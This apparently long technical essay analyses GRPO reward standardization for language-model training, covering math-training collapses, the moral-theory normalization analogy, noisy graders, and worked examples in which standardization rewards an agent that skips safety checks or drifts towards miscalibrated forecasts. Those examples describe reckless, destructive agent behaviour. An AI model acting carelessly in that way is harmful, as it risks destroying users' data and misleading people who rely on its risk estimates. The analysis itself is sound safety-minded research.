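| 1.5B, GSM8K, filter on correctness | 75.4% | 73.8% |
| 7B, MATH, no filter | 0% | 67.5% |
| 7B, MATH, filter on full reward | 0% | 63.9% |
| 7B, MATH, filter on correctness | 64.7% | 66.5% |

The two columns differ only in whether rewards are divided by the standard deviation, and removing that division prevented every collapse. The centered 7-billion-parameter runs without a correctness filter improved on their starting scores of about 51% and 52%. On GSM8K, centering without a filter left the model roughly where it began. The correctness filter works differently, by removing the all-wrong groups in which length is the only difference.

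Reducing the maximum length penalty from 0.3 to 0.1 did not help; the unfiltered standardized run still fell to 5.5%. In all-wrong groups, standardization cancels the penalty's coefficient, as it did with the small prediction reward in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Giving a secondary goal a small coefficient therefore does not limit its influence in these groups.

The collapse also depended on which wrong answers the penalty favoured. Two versions, one favouring long wrong answers and the other correctly formatted ones, did not cause a collapse within 40 steps. Padding an answer leaves the solution intact, but making it very short destroys the solution. The collapse also requires many groups in which every answer is wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 91.3% of GSM8K problems produced at most one such group per batch of 32, so the length penalty had little opportunity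 to cause harm.

Every figure in the table comes from a single run, except the standardized GSM8K results, which are averages of four runs. The collapses are too large and consistent to be chance, but differences of a few points between the runs that did not collapse mean little.

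## Is there a good case for giving every prompt equal weight?

Many teams still divide by the spread of each prompt's rewards, and there are serious reasons to, even though the division ruined Yu's maths runs and gave comfort too much weight relative to collisions in Plan-R1. A learning rate that suits one prompt can be far too large or too small for another, and the division corrects for this. Giving every prompt the same influence is also a defensible default when nobody knows how the reward units of different prompts compare.

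### The spread as a guide to step size

A gradient is the best direction only at the current parameters. Curvature measures how fast that direction changes as the parameters move. Steps need to be shorter where curvature is higher to avoid overshooting, but unnecessarily short steps slow progress. The textbook step size for a smooth function is 1/L, where L is an upper limit on its curvature.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* proves that the variance of a prompt's rewards limits the curvature of its expected reward. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, and rewards are 0 or 1, the curvature of p is at most 4X²p(1 − p). X is a constant that depends on the model, and p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward. This limit is about 25 times as high for a question with a 50% success rate as for one with a 1% rate, so the policy can take a longer step on the second question.

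This seems to support dividing by the variance, but GRPO divides by its square root, the standard deviation. The paper justifies the square root by showing that a GRPO step is short enough for the curvature to stay below 2.5X²√(p(1 − p)) throughout. But another lemma in the paper shows that the variance changes only by a limited factor over a short step, which would justify dividing by the variance too. So the argument supports taking longer steps for low-spread prompts, but it doesn't favor the standard deviation over the variance.

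The main theorem gives an upper limit on the smallest expected squared gradient of a question's success rate in T steps:

centering: 2n(1 − p₀)X² / T

standardization: 2.5s̄ · 2n(1 − p₀)X² / T

Here n is the number of questions, p₀ is the question's initial success rate and s̄ is its average spread over the run. The limit for standardization is lower if s̄ is below 0.4. A reward of 0 or 1 has a spread of 0.4 when the success rate is 20% or 80%, so standardization lowers the limit for questions whose success rate stays below 20% or above 80%. For a question that stays at 50%, standardization raises the limit by 25%. Both formulas are upper limits, so a lower one doesn't prove that a method learns faster.

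The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct response per question, and a simplified policy that scores responses by weighted sums of fixed features. It also assumes that the features of different questions are exactly orthogonal, so an update for one question doesn't affect the answers to any other.

Under that last assumption, the argument also applies to prompts with unequal stakes. Multiplying a prompt's rewards by 100 multiplies both its gradient and its curvature by 100. The step size 1/L shrinks by the same factor, so the parameters move as far as before. If prompts don't interact, the policy can learn the dose question and the comma question at the same speed and eventually get both right.

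If prompts interact, giving each prompt its own step size also weights it relative to the others. The paper measured the angles between the gradients of 4,950 pairs of GSM8K questions. The gradients were nearly orthogonal at the start, but late in training the cosines had a standard deviation of about 0.13. Even cosines this small can matter, because a batch adds up many gradients. If 64 gradients are equally long and their cosines vary independently around zero by 0.13, the sum of the other 63 typically has a component along any one gradient that is about as large as that gradient, in the same or the opposite direction.

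### Results on school maths

The paper's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model favour the division. The 7-billion-parameter results below come from a run that began with 68% of the training problems already solved. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | 1.5B, easy GSM8K | 1.5B, hard GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 7B, MATH training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt standardization | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% | 85.9% |
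| Batch-wide spread | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% | 85.4% |
| Centering only | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% | 86.1% |

Every method used the learning rate that worked best for centering, so the comparison didn't favor standardization. The methods performed alike for the first 100 steps. On hard problems, standardization then led centering by about 7 points at step 300 and by about 3 at the end. In a separate 7-billion-parameter run on harder problems, standardization finished about 6 points ahead of centering on the AMC, a mathematics competition, but each method had only one run.

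These rewards were all 0 or 1, and every problem was equally important. With groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation then changes the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.5. The gains are evidence that a mild shift of weight towards very hard and very easy problems helps, but they provide little evidence about the effect of removing a hundredfold difference in stakes.

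The paper also proposes a variant, IS-GRPO, that keeps the step sizes without changing the objective. It chooses questions with probability proportional to their spread and then divides by the spread. A question with half the spread gets twice the weight but comes up half as often, so the expected update follows the ordinary average reward. The convergence proof for this variant doesn't need orthogonality. In the 7-billion-parameter run, it reached 87.1%, slightly ahead of the other three, partly because it stopped sampling questions that the model had already solved.

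### Limiting the damage from a faulty grader

Standardization also limits the effect of a single extreme reward. Suppose a bug gives one response in a group of eight a reward of 1,000,000 and the rest get 0. Centering alone gives that response an advantage of 875,000, while standardization gives it 2.65, the maximum for a group of eight.

Dividing by each group's own spread confines the bug's damage to one group, so it protects training better than dividing by a batch-wide spread. In a batch of 32 such groups, the bug would raise the common divisor to about 58,500. The faulty response would get an advantage of 15, and a right answer in an evenly split group would get less than 0.00001, so the policy would learn almost nothing from the other 31 groups. Capping the length of the whole gradient has a similar problem, because the faulty group would supply nearly all of the capped update.

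But dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small faults, as it did the penalty for an unnecessary zoom, so a mistaken extra 0.001 can also become 2.65. When the developer knows the legitimate range of rewards, clipping to that range limits a mistaken reward of a million without enlarging the 0.001.

A limit on size also doesn't help when the grader consistently rewards the wrong thing. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with standardized rewards and deliberately damaged graders. When the grader checked only the format of an answer, the model kept 30% of the normal gain in accuracy in one run and 16% in another. When the grader reversed 10% of its verdicts at random, the two runs kept 91% and 106%.

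Hou partly credits standardization for the second result. Random reversals at rate ε change the expected reward from r to (1 − 2ε)r + ε, a positive affine transformation, which standardization would cancel. However, GRPO standardizes the reversed verdicts, not their expected values. If half the answers are right, reversing 10% of the verdicts still leaves about half the rewards at 1. The spread stays the same, so dividing by it can't make up for the 20% smaller gradient. The Adam optimizer, which Hou also mentions, can compensate for a uniform reduction like this. The experiment had no runs that only centered the rewards while using damaged graders, so it doesn't show whether standardization helped.

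### Equal say for moral theories

The philosophical case comes from work on how to choose when unsure which moral theory is true. Someone in this position could give each theory a probability, score every option under each theory, multiply the scores by the probabilities, and choose the option with the highest total. But the theories have no obvious common unit, so it is unclear whether breaking a promise is worse according to Kant than wasting a thousand dollars is according to a utilitarian.

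*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) looks for a scale that gives equally probable theories equal influence over decisions, a principle it calls "equal say". One reason to want this is to avoid fanaticism, where a very improbable theory can determine the decision because it assigns the largest values. Suppose someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and 0.0001% sure of a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories value a saved life equally, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

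Their preferred remedy is variance normalization, which rescales every theory's scores to have the same variance. They describe this as comparing theories "via their z-scores", and GRPO's standardization is the same operation.

They first reject a simpler rule that gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. Suppose Sophie gives 1% credence to an absolute ban on lying and 99% to a version of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Equal ranges would make lying to a murderer at the door as bad as that outcome, so Sophie would have to tell the truth and let the murderer find her family. The ban gets this much influence because it puts nearly every option at one of two extremes. This gives it a high variance for its range, so variance normalization scales it down.

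They also offer two formal arguments for variance normalization. The first starts from the fact that a theory that scores all options equally has no influence. A theory's ordinary geometric distance from such indifference is proportional to its standard deviation, so equal distance requires equal variance. The second concerns the gain from a tiny increase in a theory's probability, measured by its own scores. Under assumptions of ignorance about the other theories, only variance normalization makes this gain the same for every theory.

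The same problem could arise in training if one prompt's rewards ran into the thousands for no good reason. Without normalization, that prompt could dominate the update, just as the near-absolute ban on lying dominates the decision. If nobody can tell whether the prompt's reward scale is meaningful, giving every prompt equal weight prevents a possibly arbitrary scale from determining its influence.

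Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord limit their argument to comparing statistical methods with one another, and don't claim that such methods beat other approaches. They also record the objection that it is possible to be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so a theory on which little is at stake should count for little. Prompts have no more claim to fairness than theories do. Giving each prompt equal influence doesn't treat the users behind the prompts equally either, because a user who asks a hundred questions gets a hundred times the influence of a user who asks one.

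### Why the philosophers reject normalizing each situation separately

The same paper distinguishes narrow from broad normalization. Narrow normalization rescales the theories separately in each decision situation, using only the options available there. Broad normalization sets one scale for each theory across all the situations the person might face. The authors choose the broad form for two reasons.

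The narrow form can produce cycles. Their proof uses three options and three theories with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%:

| Option | Theory R (40%) | Theory S (30%) | Theory T (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If only two options are available, narrow normalization reduces each theory to a vote for the option it ranks higher. B beats A by 70% to 30%, C beats B by 70% to 30%, and A beats C by 60% to 40%. Broad normalization over these three options leaves the scores unchanged because all three theories have the same variance. The expected scores are then 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, so C wins whichever other options are available.

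Their main reason is that narrow normalization doesn't let a theory treat some decisions as more serious than others. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. If every decision gets the same variance under every theory, that difference disappears.

They accept that the narrow form is easier for people to use, because it only requires comparing the options at hand. That advantage hardly matters in training, where a program can compute a single spread over thousands of prompts.

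### How well the analogy fits

The analogy fits best when training uses several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each reward corresponds to a moral theory, each prompt to a decision situation, and each response to an option. *MO-GRPO* and the similar method GDPO standardize each reward within each prompt before adding the rewards together, which is narrow variance normalization. The remaining differences are that a group is only a sample of the possible responses, and that developers choose weights for their rewards, whereas the philosophers use probabilities.

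Both objections also apply when each reward is standardized separately. If R, S and T are rewards with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, training on groups of two reinforces B over A, C over B, and A over C. The problem with stakes needs only two rewards. Suppose one answer about commas scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.99 for safety, while another scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Standardizing each reward gives the first answer +1 and −1 and the second −1 and +1. With equal weights, both total zero, so a difference of 0.01 in safety cancels a difference of 1 in helpfulness.

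With a single reward, there is no other theory to compare it with, and standardization doesn't change which response in a group scores best, so this kind of cycle can't arise. The objection about stakes still applies to trade-offs between prompts, because the standardized reward no longer reflects that the dose question is more serious than the comma question.

A defender of GRPO could instead treat each prompt as a theory and each complete policy as an option, as the comparison with Sen's work treated prompts as persons. Every prompt would then have equal influence over the policy. But Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord weight the options by probabilities fixed in advance. They warn that if the scale changes as a person learns, the person may have to make choices they know they will regret. GRPO computes the spread from the current policy's responses, so the scale changes throughout training.

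The philosophical argument therefore supports using a separate divisor for each reward source more strongly than using one for each prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* uses unrelated rewards for helpfulness and safety. Giving each reward model its own divisor would give the two sets of prompts comparable influence while still letting some safety prompts matter more than others.

### What happens to noise

A small reward spread often means there was little to learn from a prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each reward as the response's true quality plus random error from the grader. The reward variance within a group is then roughly the variance of true quality plus the variance of the error.

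Suppose the reward error has a standard deviation of 0.1 on every prompt. On a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 1, error makes up 1% of the variance in rewards. On a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.05, error makes up 80%. Standardization gives both prompts advantages of the same overall size, whereas centering alone makes the second prompt's advantages about a ninth as large as the first's.

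Li and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 real user prompts, with rewards from a learned reward model. They removed the division under three versions of the reward, two of which also favoured responses that differed from the rest of the group. The scores are win rates as judged by GPT-4o:

| Reward | AlpacaEval, divided | AlpacaEval, centered | Arena-Hard creative writing, divided | Arena-Hard creative writing, centered |
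|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality and unusual wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Quality and unusual meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Centering did better in five of the six comparisons. The Arena-Hard scores have margins of about three to four points, and no training runs were repeated, but the consistency across rewards makes the result less likely to be chance. The cause is less certain, because the experiment didn't vary the grader's error, and removing the division also changed the balance between the rewards and the KL penalty. On competition maths with exact rewards of 0 or 1, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 23.4% with the division and 23.5% without it, as the grader-error explanation predicts.

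*RAGEN-2*, a study of agents that act over several turns, reaches a similar view of low-spread prompts. It proves that the signal-to-noise ratio of a prompt's gradient is at most √G times the spread of rewards divided by the standard deviation of the error. This bound is weak because the spread of rewards includes the error, so the bound never falls below √G, even when the rewards are pure noise. The same proof works with the spread of true quality instead, and that bound falls to zero when the rewards are pure noise. Dividing a prompt's gradient by a constant leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged, but it gives a noisy prompt more weight in the batch.

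In one experiment, *RAGEN-2* sorted prompts from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by the variance of their rewards and trained a separate model on each quarter. The models trained on the two highest-variance quarters solved 21.1% and 19.5% of puzzles, while those trained on the two lowest solved 10.7% and 11.0%. The paper's remedy is to skip low-variance prompts, whereas standardization gives them extra weight.

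Yet the same paper contains the most striking result in favour of dividing by the standard deviation. On FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses slippery ice, GRPO peaked at a 70.9% success rate and Dr. GRPO at 23.2%. On the other three tasks compared, the two were within a point of each other. Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss depends on response length, so the division may not explain the whole gap. Removing the division also changes the size of the task gradient relative to the KL and entropy gradients, which *RAGEN-2* found to be roughly constant across prompts. If the task gradient became too weak on FrozenLake, a higher learning rate alone wouldn't have fixed the balance.

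In other settings, whether to divide by the standard deviation hardly matters. Hou compared four variants of GRPO on a 1-billion-parameter model, with two runs of 80 steps each, and their average accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% in a single run of the standard method. Two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points, so these results are not evidence that Dr. GRPO is better. The rewards were again 0 or 1, so the division could change the weights only slightly.

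### When to divide

The case for per-prompt division is strongest when prompts are about equally important, rewards are reliable, and success rates differ widely. Standardization then speeds up learning on very hard and very easy prompts with little harm to learning on the others. The division is also defensible when the unit of reward varies from prompt to prompt, as it may when a model grader rates each prompt's responses against a different checklist.

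The case for equal weight also depends on how the grader's error varies across prompts. If the error is about equally large on every prompt, standardization gives too much weight to prompts whose responses differ little in quality. If the error grows in proportion to the spread of a prompt's rewards, centering alone gives the noisiest prompts the most weight, and dividing by the spread corrects this. A developer can check which case applies by grading the same responses several times and comparing the variation between repeated scores with the spread of each group.

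These arguments don't justify dividing by each prompt's standard deviation when one grader scores all prompts in a trustworthy unit and mistakes matter far more on some prompts than on others.

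## What happens to one catastrophic response in a group?

In a group of G responses, per-prompt standardization limits the magnitude of every advantage to the square root of G − 1, however extreme the reward. Once a response is far worse than the rest of its group, lowering its reward further hardly changes the update. Training can therefore favour a risky behaviour whose rare disasters lose far more reward than it otherwise gains.

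### A limit set by group size

Unless all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages add up to 0 and their squares add up to G. Suppose one response has advantage a. The other G − 1 advantages must then add up to −a, and their squares have the smallest total when each equals −a/(G − 1). That total is a²/(G − 1), so

a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G, and therefore a² ≤ G − 1.

The limit is 2.65 for a group of 8, 3.87 for 16 and 7.94 for 64. Group size here means the number of rewards the program pools. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, the program pooled the rewards from every step of four attempts at a task, up to 200 in all, which raised the limit to about 14 and made advantages of 5 to 9 possible.

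Consider a group of eight in which four responses earn 0, three earn 1, and the reward of the last one varies:

| Last reward | Its advantage | Advantage of a response worth 0 | Advantage of a response worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| −10 | −2.62 | +0.251 | +0.539 |
| −1,000 | −2.65 | +0.377 | +0.380 |
| −1,000,000 | −2.65 | +0.378 | +0.378 |

Increasing the last response's loss from 10 to a million changes its standardized advantage by about 1%. With centering alone, the advantage would go from −9.1 to −875,000.

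The advantages of the other responses change more. The responses worth 1 and 0 have advantages 2 apart without a catastrophic response, but only 0.003 apart when one response loses 1,000, so training hardly distinguishes them. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves this in general. As one reward moves towards plus or minus infinity, its advantage approaches ±√(G − 1), every other advantage approaches 1/√(G − 1) with the opposite sign, and the differences between the others approach zero.

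They also measured the effect in 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses scored by a reward model. They shifted one reward per group by 16 times the standard deviation of all the saved rewards. After standardization, the differences in advantage among the other 15 responses typically shrank to 3.6% of their original size. With a shift a quarter as large, they shrank to 14.5%.

The total penalty is also limited when a group contains several disasters. If k of the G responses lose a huge amount and the rest are about equal, each disaster gets a standardized reward of about −√((G − k)/k). This follows from the earlier formula for two reward values, which *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also derives. In a group of 16, one disaster gets −3.87, while eight get −1 each, for a total about twice as large.

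### A trivial fault gets the same advantage

Even a tiny penalty can push a response's standardized reward to the limit, as with the penalty for an unnecessary zoom that Lin and colleagues considered. If one of several otherwise equal responses is penalized, its distance below the mean and the group's standard deviation are both proportional to the penalty, so dividing one by the other cancels it. For example, seven rewards of 1 and one of 0.999 give the last response −2.65. This is slightly lower than the −2.62 for the loss of 10 in the table, because the other responses there differ a little among themselves.

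*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* tested whether a smaller coefficient helps when a minor reward is the main difference between failed attempts. With prediction-reward coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, respectively, and all three agents ended with a success rate of 1% or less on simulated household tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation returned the agent's performance to that of an agent trained without the prediction reward.

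### When carelessness pays

Suppose an agent's careful response checks a command before running it and earns 0. A careless response skips the check to save time and usually earns 1, but with probability 1% it destroys something and earns −1,000. The expected reward of a careless response is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −9, so the agent should always check.

In this example, each group has eight careful and eight careless responses, and each careless response has an independent 1% risk of catastrophe. The table gives the total advantage of the eight careless responses, calculated from the formulas. If one parameter controls how often the policy is careless, each group's contribution to that parameter's gradient is proportional to this total.

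| Disasters in the group | Share of groups | Total, standardized | Total, centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | +8.00 | +4.0 |
| One | 7.5% | −2.05 | −496.5 |
| Two | 0.3% | −3.01 | −997.0 |
| Average over all groups | | +7.22 | −36.0 |

Standardized training makes carelessness more likely, while centered training makes it less likely. In a group without a disaster, standardization doubles each careless response's advantage for saving time from +0.5 to +1. In a group with one disaster, it shrinks the careless responses' total advantage from −496.5 to −2.05, and disasters are too rare for this smaller penalty to outweigh the time-saving gains in other groups.

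The push toward carelessness weakens as careless responses become more common, but it doesn't reverse. When 15 of the 16 responses are careless, 86% of groups contain no disaster, and in those groups the one careful response gets −3.87, the lowest possible advantage. In most of the other groups, it gets only about +0.25. The careless responses' total advantage therefore still averages about +3.3.

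How likely would a disaster have to be before standardized training turned against carelessness? With eight careless responses in 16, the threshold hardly depends on the loss:

| Reward after a disaster | Carelessness has a negative expected reward above | Standardized training discourages it above |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 9.1% | 19.4% |
| −100 | 0.99% | 16.1% |
| −1,000 | 0.10% | 15.8% |
| −1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 15.8% |

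When a careless response has a 15% risk of losing a million, its expected reward is about −150,000, but standardized training still reinforces it. Centering without dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct threshold in every row, because its expected total advantage has the same sign as the expected reward.

The reversal needs at least three reward values. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that with rewards of 0 and 1, the expected standardized update is the true gradient multiplied by a positive number between 2(G − 1)/G and √(G − 1). If saving time earned nothing, the only rewards would be 0 and −1,000. Groups without a disaster would then have no effect, and the average total for the careless responses would be −0.16, so the update would correctly, though weakly, discourage carelessness.

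This also limits what we can conclude from a lemma in *Gradient Coupling* (2025), which shows that an action that adds a risk of failure has a negative expected advantage unless the policy always takes it. The derivation leaves out the standard deviation for convenience. This is harmless when success and failure are the only outcomes, but the example of the agent that skips its checks shows that it matters once a third outcome is possible.

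The example assumes that nothing in a careless response reveals whether it will end in disaster. If some careless responses contain a visibly destructive command and others don't, the destructive ones always score lowest in their group and get a negative advantage. Training can then make those responses less likely, even while making carelessness in general more likely. The calculation applies most directly to agents whose actions have uncertain consequences.

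### Larger groups remove the reversal slowly

With the same 1% risk and half of each group careless, these are the average advantages of a careless response under standardization:

| Group size | Groups without a disaster | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | +0.98 |
| 16 | 92% | +0.90 |
| 64 | 72% | +0.69 |
| 256 | 28% | +0.22 |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | −0.06 |

The careless response's average advantage changes from positive to negative at a group size of about 560. In a group of two, only the order of the rewards matters, and the careless response gets the higher reward 99% of the time. In the large-group limit that Vojnovic and Yun derived, its average advantage is −0.064, so the standardized update has the right sign. *DeepSeekMath* uses 64 responses per question, which is far too few to approach this limit.

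### Why the estimate is biased

The true standard deviation of the rewards in this example is about 70.6. A group of 16 without a disaster has a standard deviation of 0.5, so dividing by it makes the advantages 141 times as large as dividing by the true value would. A group with one disaster has a standard deviation of 242, which makes the advantages less than a third as large. Standardization therefore gives the least weight to the groups that contain evidence of the disaster.

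*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for right-or-wrong rewards. It compares a right answer's advantage with the value computed from the true success rate. When that rate is below 1/G, the standardized advantage is too small on average in groups containing both right and wrong answers. For example, if 1% of answers are right, a right answer lies 9.95 true standard deviations above the mean, but its advantage in a group of eight is at most 2.65. By symmetry, a failure that occurs 1% of the time should have an advantage of −9.95, but in a group of eight it can get no lower than −2.65.

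Yang and colleagues find a bias in centered advantages only when they leave out groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. The error averages to zero over all groups, although the paper's title could suggest that centering has the same problem.

*REINFORCE++* proves that the standardized advantage is biased for every finite group size, assuming normally distributed rewards. Because that distribution is symmetric, a response that is better than average still gets a positive advantage on average, so we can conclude little about catastrophes from the theorem alone. A reversal like the one above requires asymmetric rewards, such as frequent small gains and rare large losses. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, find a bias with practical consequences when every response in a group faces the same random outcome, whereas the risks here are independent.

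### The case for limiting outliers

Centering gives the right update on average in the careless example, but the updates are very noisy. The total for the careless responses averages −36 per group with a standard deviation of about 141, because it is usually +4 and occasionally about −500. A larger loss makes the updates noisier, and an extreme reward may also be a grading error, like the faulty reward of 1,000,000 in the previous section.

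*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) addresses outliers by replacing the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the rewards from their median. It samples one extra response so that the group has an odd size, and leaves the median response out of the update. On GSM8K school maths problems, the method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy from 78.9% to 83.5% with two responses per prompt and from 81.3% to 84.0% with four. With eight responses, the gain was only 0.07 points.

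Kim attributes the gains to fewer advantages with the wrong sign, since one very high reward can pull the mean above the rewards of responses that are really better than average. To support this, Kim reversed the signs of randomly chosen advantages during training, which lowered accuracy. The experiment is less direct evidence than it looks, because random reversals weaken the expected gradient, whereas errors in the group mean only add noise to it, by the earlier argument about baselines.

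The median method also does not limit the advantage of a catastrophic response. In a group of nine with four rewards of 0, four of 1 and one of −1,000, the median is 0 and the median absolute deviation is 1, so the catastrophic response gets an advantage of −1,000. This preserves the size of the loss but risks an enormous update. The divisor is also zero whenever more than half the rewards are equal, which always happens with right-or-wrong rewards in a group of odd size. The small constant ε then determines the size of the update.

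Li and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable if a method only subtracts a robust centre and divides by one number per group. When one reward goes to infinity, either its own advantage grows without limit or the differences between the other responses' advantages vanish. To avoid this, they replace each reward's distance u from the centre with u/√(1 + (u/κ)²), which never exceeds κ in size, before dividing. In the test with shifted rewards, this preserved 52% of the differences among the other 15 responses, compared with 3.5% for the usual standardization with a robust centre.

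The benefit in training was smaller. The comparison used GSPO, a variant of GRPO with the same standardized advantages, to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a learned reward model. Changing only the advantages raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks by 1.0 point over three runs, though one benchmark did not improve and another fell slightly. The full method, which also weights responses differently, raised the average by 4.0 points.

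This correction treats a loss of 1,000 as a loss of about 1. That is sensible for a grading error, but it makes matters worse when the catastrophe is real, such as a destroyed database. In the careless example, with κ = 1 and a centre computed from the whole group at once, a group with one disaster gives the eight careless responses a total of about +5.5, whereas standardization gave −2.05. The group would count against carelessness only if at least four of the eight ended in disaster.

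You can't tell from the rewards alone which of the two has happened. In *STAR-GRPO*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for rewards that are too high. A genuine set of rewards and an inflated one can look exactly alike, so no test based on a single score can reliably separate them. They therefore score each response twice and give it less weight when the training score exceeds the second score by more than usual. They apply the weight before computing the group's centre and scale, because reducing a suspicious response's advantage afterwards wouldn't undo its reward's effect on the advantages of all the others.

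In a medical reasoning task, Tian and colleagues used a judge with a checklist to produce the training score and a judge without one to produce the second score. Their method raised the rating from a third judge, which wasn't used in training, from 0.27 to 0.32, and lowered the rate of overclaiming from 24.6% to 22.0%. This is evidence for limiting high rewards that a second assessment doesn't support, but the same reasoning gives no grounds for shrinking a very low reward that a second grader confirms.

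## What happens when all responses in a group share the same luck?

In the careless-agent example, each careless response had its own 1% risk of disaster, so one group could contain both lucky and unlucky responses. Often, a single random draw applies to the whole group instead. A program that trains a model to forecast elections scores every sampled forecast against the one result that occurred. A program that trains an agent in a simulator may start every attempt from the same random seed. Sakib (2026) explains in *Luck Is Not Skill* that the reason for sharing a seed is that separate luck can make one of two equally good attempts look better.

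When all responses in a group share the same luck, the group's standard deviation measures only how much their rewards differ in that one state of the world. Dividing by it therefore scales rewards by a separate factor in each state.

### A separate unit for each state of the world

Suppose again that a careful response earns 0, while a careless one earns 1, or −1,000 if there is a disaster. Each group has eight careful and eight careless responses, but now a disaster affects either all the careless responses in a group or none of them. Every careless response gets a standardized advantage of +1 in the 99% of groups without a disaster and −1 in the other 1%. The average is +0.98, so training encourages carelessness, even though a careless response has an expected reward of about −9.

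The size of the loss, whether 10 or a million, has no effect because each group contains only two reward values. Training favours carelessness unless disaster is more likely than not. With separate draws, large enough groups corrected this error, but with a shared draw carelessness has an average advantage of +0.98 at any group size.

We can also describe the error as a change in probabilities. If P(s) is the probability of state s, the average standardized advantage of response y is

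A(y) = Σ P(s) · (r(y, s) − mean(s)) / spread(s)

The spread is 0.5 without a disaster and 500 with one. Dividing by the spread has the same effect as changing the odds of disaster from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 99,000. A larger loss would lower the effective odds further, to about 1 in 99 million for a loss of a million.

Multiplying the rewards in every state by the same positive number doesn't change which response has the highest expected utility, but using a different positive number for each state can. For example, dividing only the rewards in the disaster state by 1,000 would turn the loss of 1,000 into a loss of 1, and carelessness would then be the better choice. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standardized advantages stay the same even when the numbers differ between states, apart from the effect of ε.

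Centering alone gives a careless response an average advantage of −4.5, the same as with separate draws, but the estimate is noisier because a disaster appears in only 1% of groups rather than 7.7%. The total for the eight careless responses is +4 in most groups and −4,000 in the rest, so its standard deviation is about 400, compared with 141 for separate draws.

### Why an honest forecast stops being the best one

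In forecasting, a response reports a probability q that an event will happen, and the program scores it once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting the true probability gives a higher average score than any other report. The Brier reward is −(q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If the event's true probability is p, the average Brier reward is −(q − p)² − p(1 − p), which is highest at q = p.

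Honesty is optimal because the expected gain and loss from slightly changing the forecast cancel. Suppose the true risk of an accident is 1% and the forecast is also 1%. Raising the forecast slightly gains 99 times as much reward when the accident happens as it loses when it doesn't, but the accident is 99 times less likely than no accident. Standardization removes the factor of 99 from the rewards but not from the frequencies.

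To see what this does, suppose that all the forecasts in a group lie close to q. Over such a narrow range, the reward is nearly a straight line, rising with the forecast if the event happens and falling if it doesn't. Standardization removes the steepness of the line and keeps only its direction. If a forecast lies z standard deviations above the group's average forecast, its advantage is about z when the event happens and −z when it doesn't. On average, that is

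p · z + (1 − p) · (−z) = (2p − 1) · z

This expression doesn't contain q, so if p is below one half, training reinforces the lower forecasts in the group wherever the group is, and the forecasts drift towards 0. If p is above one half, they drift towards 1. With centering and the Brier reward, the average advantage is instead 2(p − q) times the forecast's distance from the group's average, so the drift stops at q = p.

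Here is a group of three forecasts under the Brier reward when the true risk is 1%:

| Forecast | Standardized, event happens | Standardized, no event | Average, standardized | Average, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −1.23 | +1.11 | +1.09 | −0.0000083 |
| 1% | 0.00 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.0000167 |
| 1.5% | +1.22 | −1.31 | −1.29 | −0.0000083 |

Centering favours the correct forecast, while standardization favours the lowest one. This difference could harm someone who relies on the forecast. If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000, it is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%. A model that reports 0.01% for a real 1% risk would lead its user to skip the precaution. A test that checks only which outcome the model rates most likely would not detect the error, because "no accident" is the more likely outcome at both probabilities.

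Ye and colleagues prove a result for any number of possible outcomes. An outcome's spread is how much the forecasts' scores would vary if that outcome occurred. In very large groups, the standardized update points towards the forecast that would be best if each outcome's probability were proportional to its true probability divided by the sum of its spread and ε. This target is correct only if all the spreads are equal.

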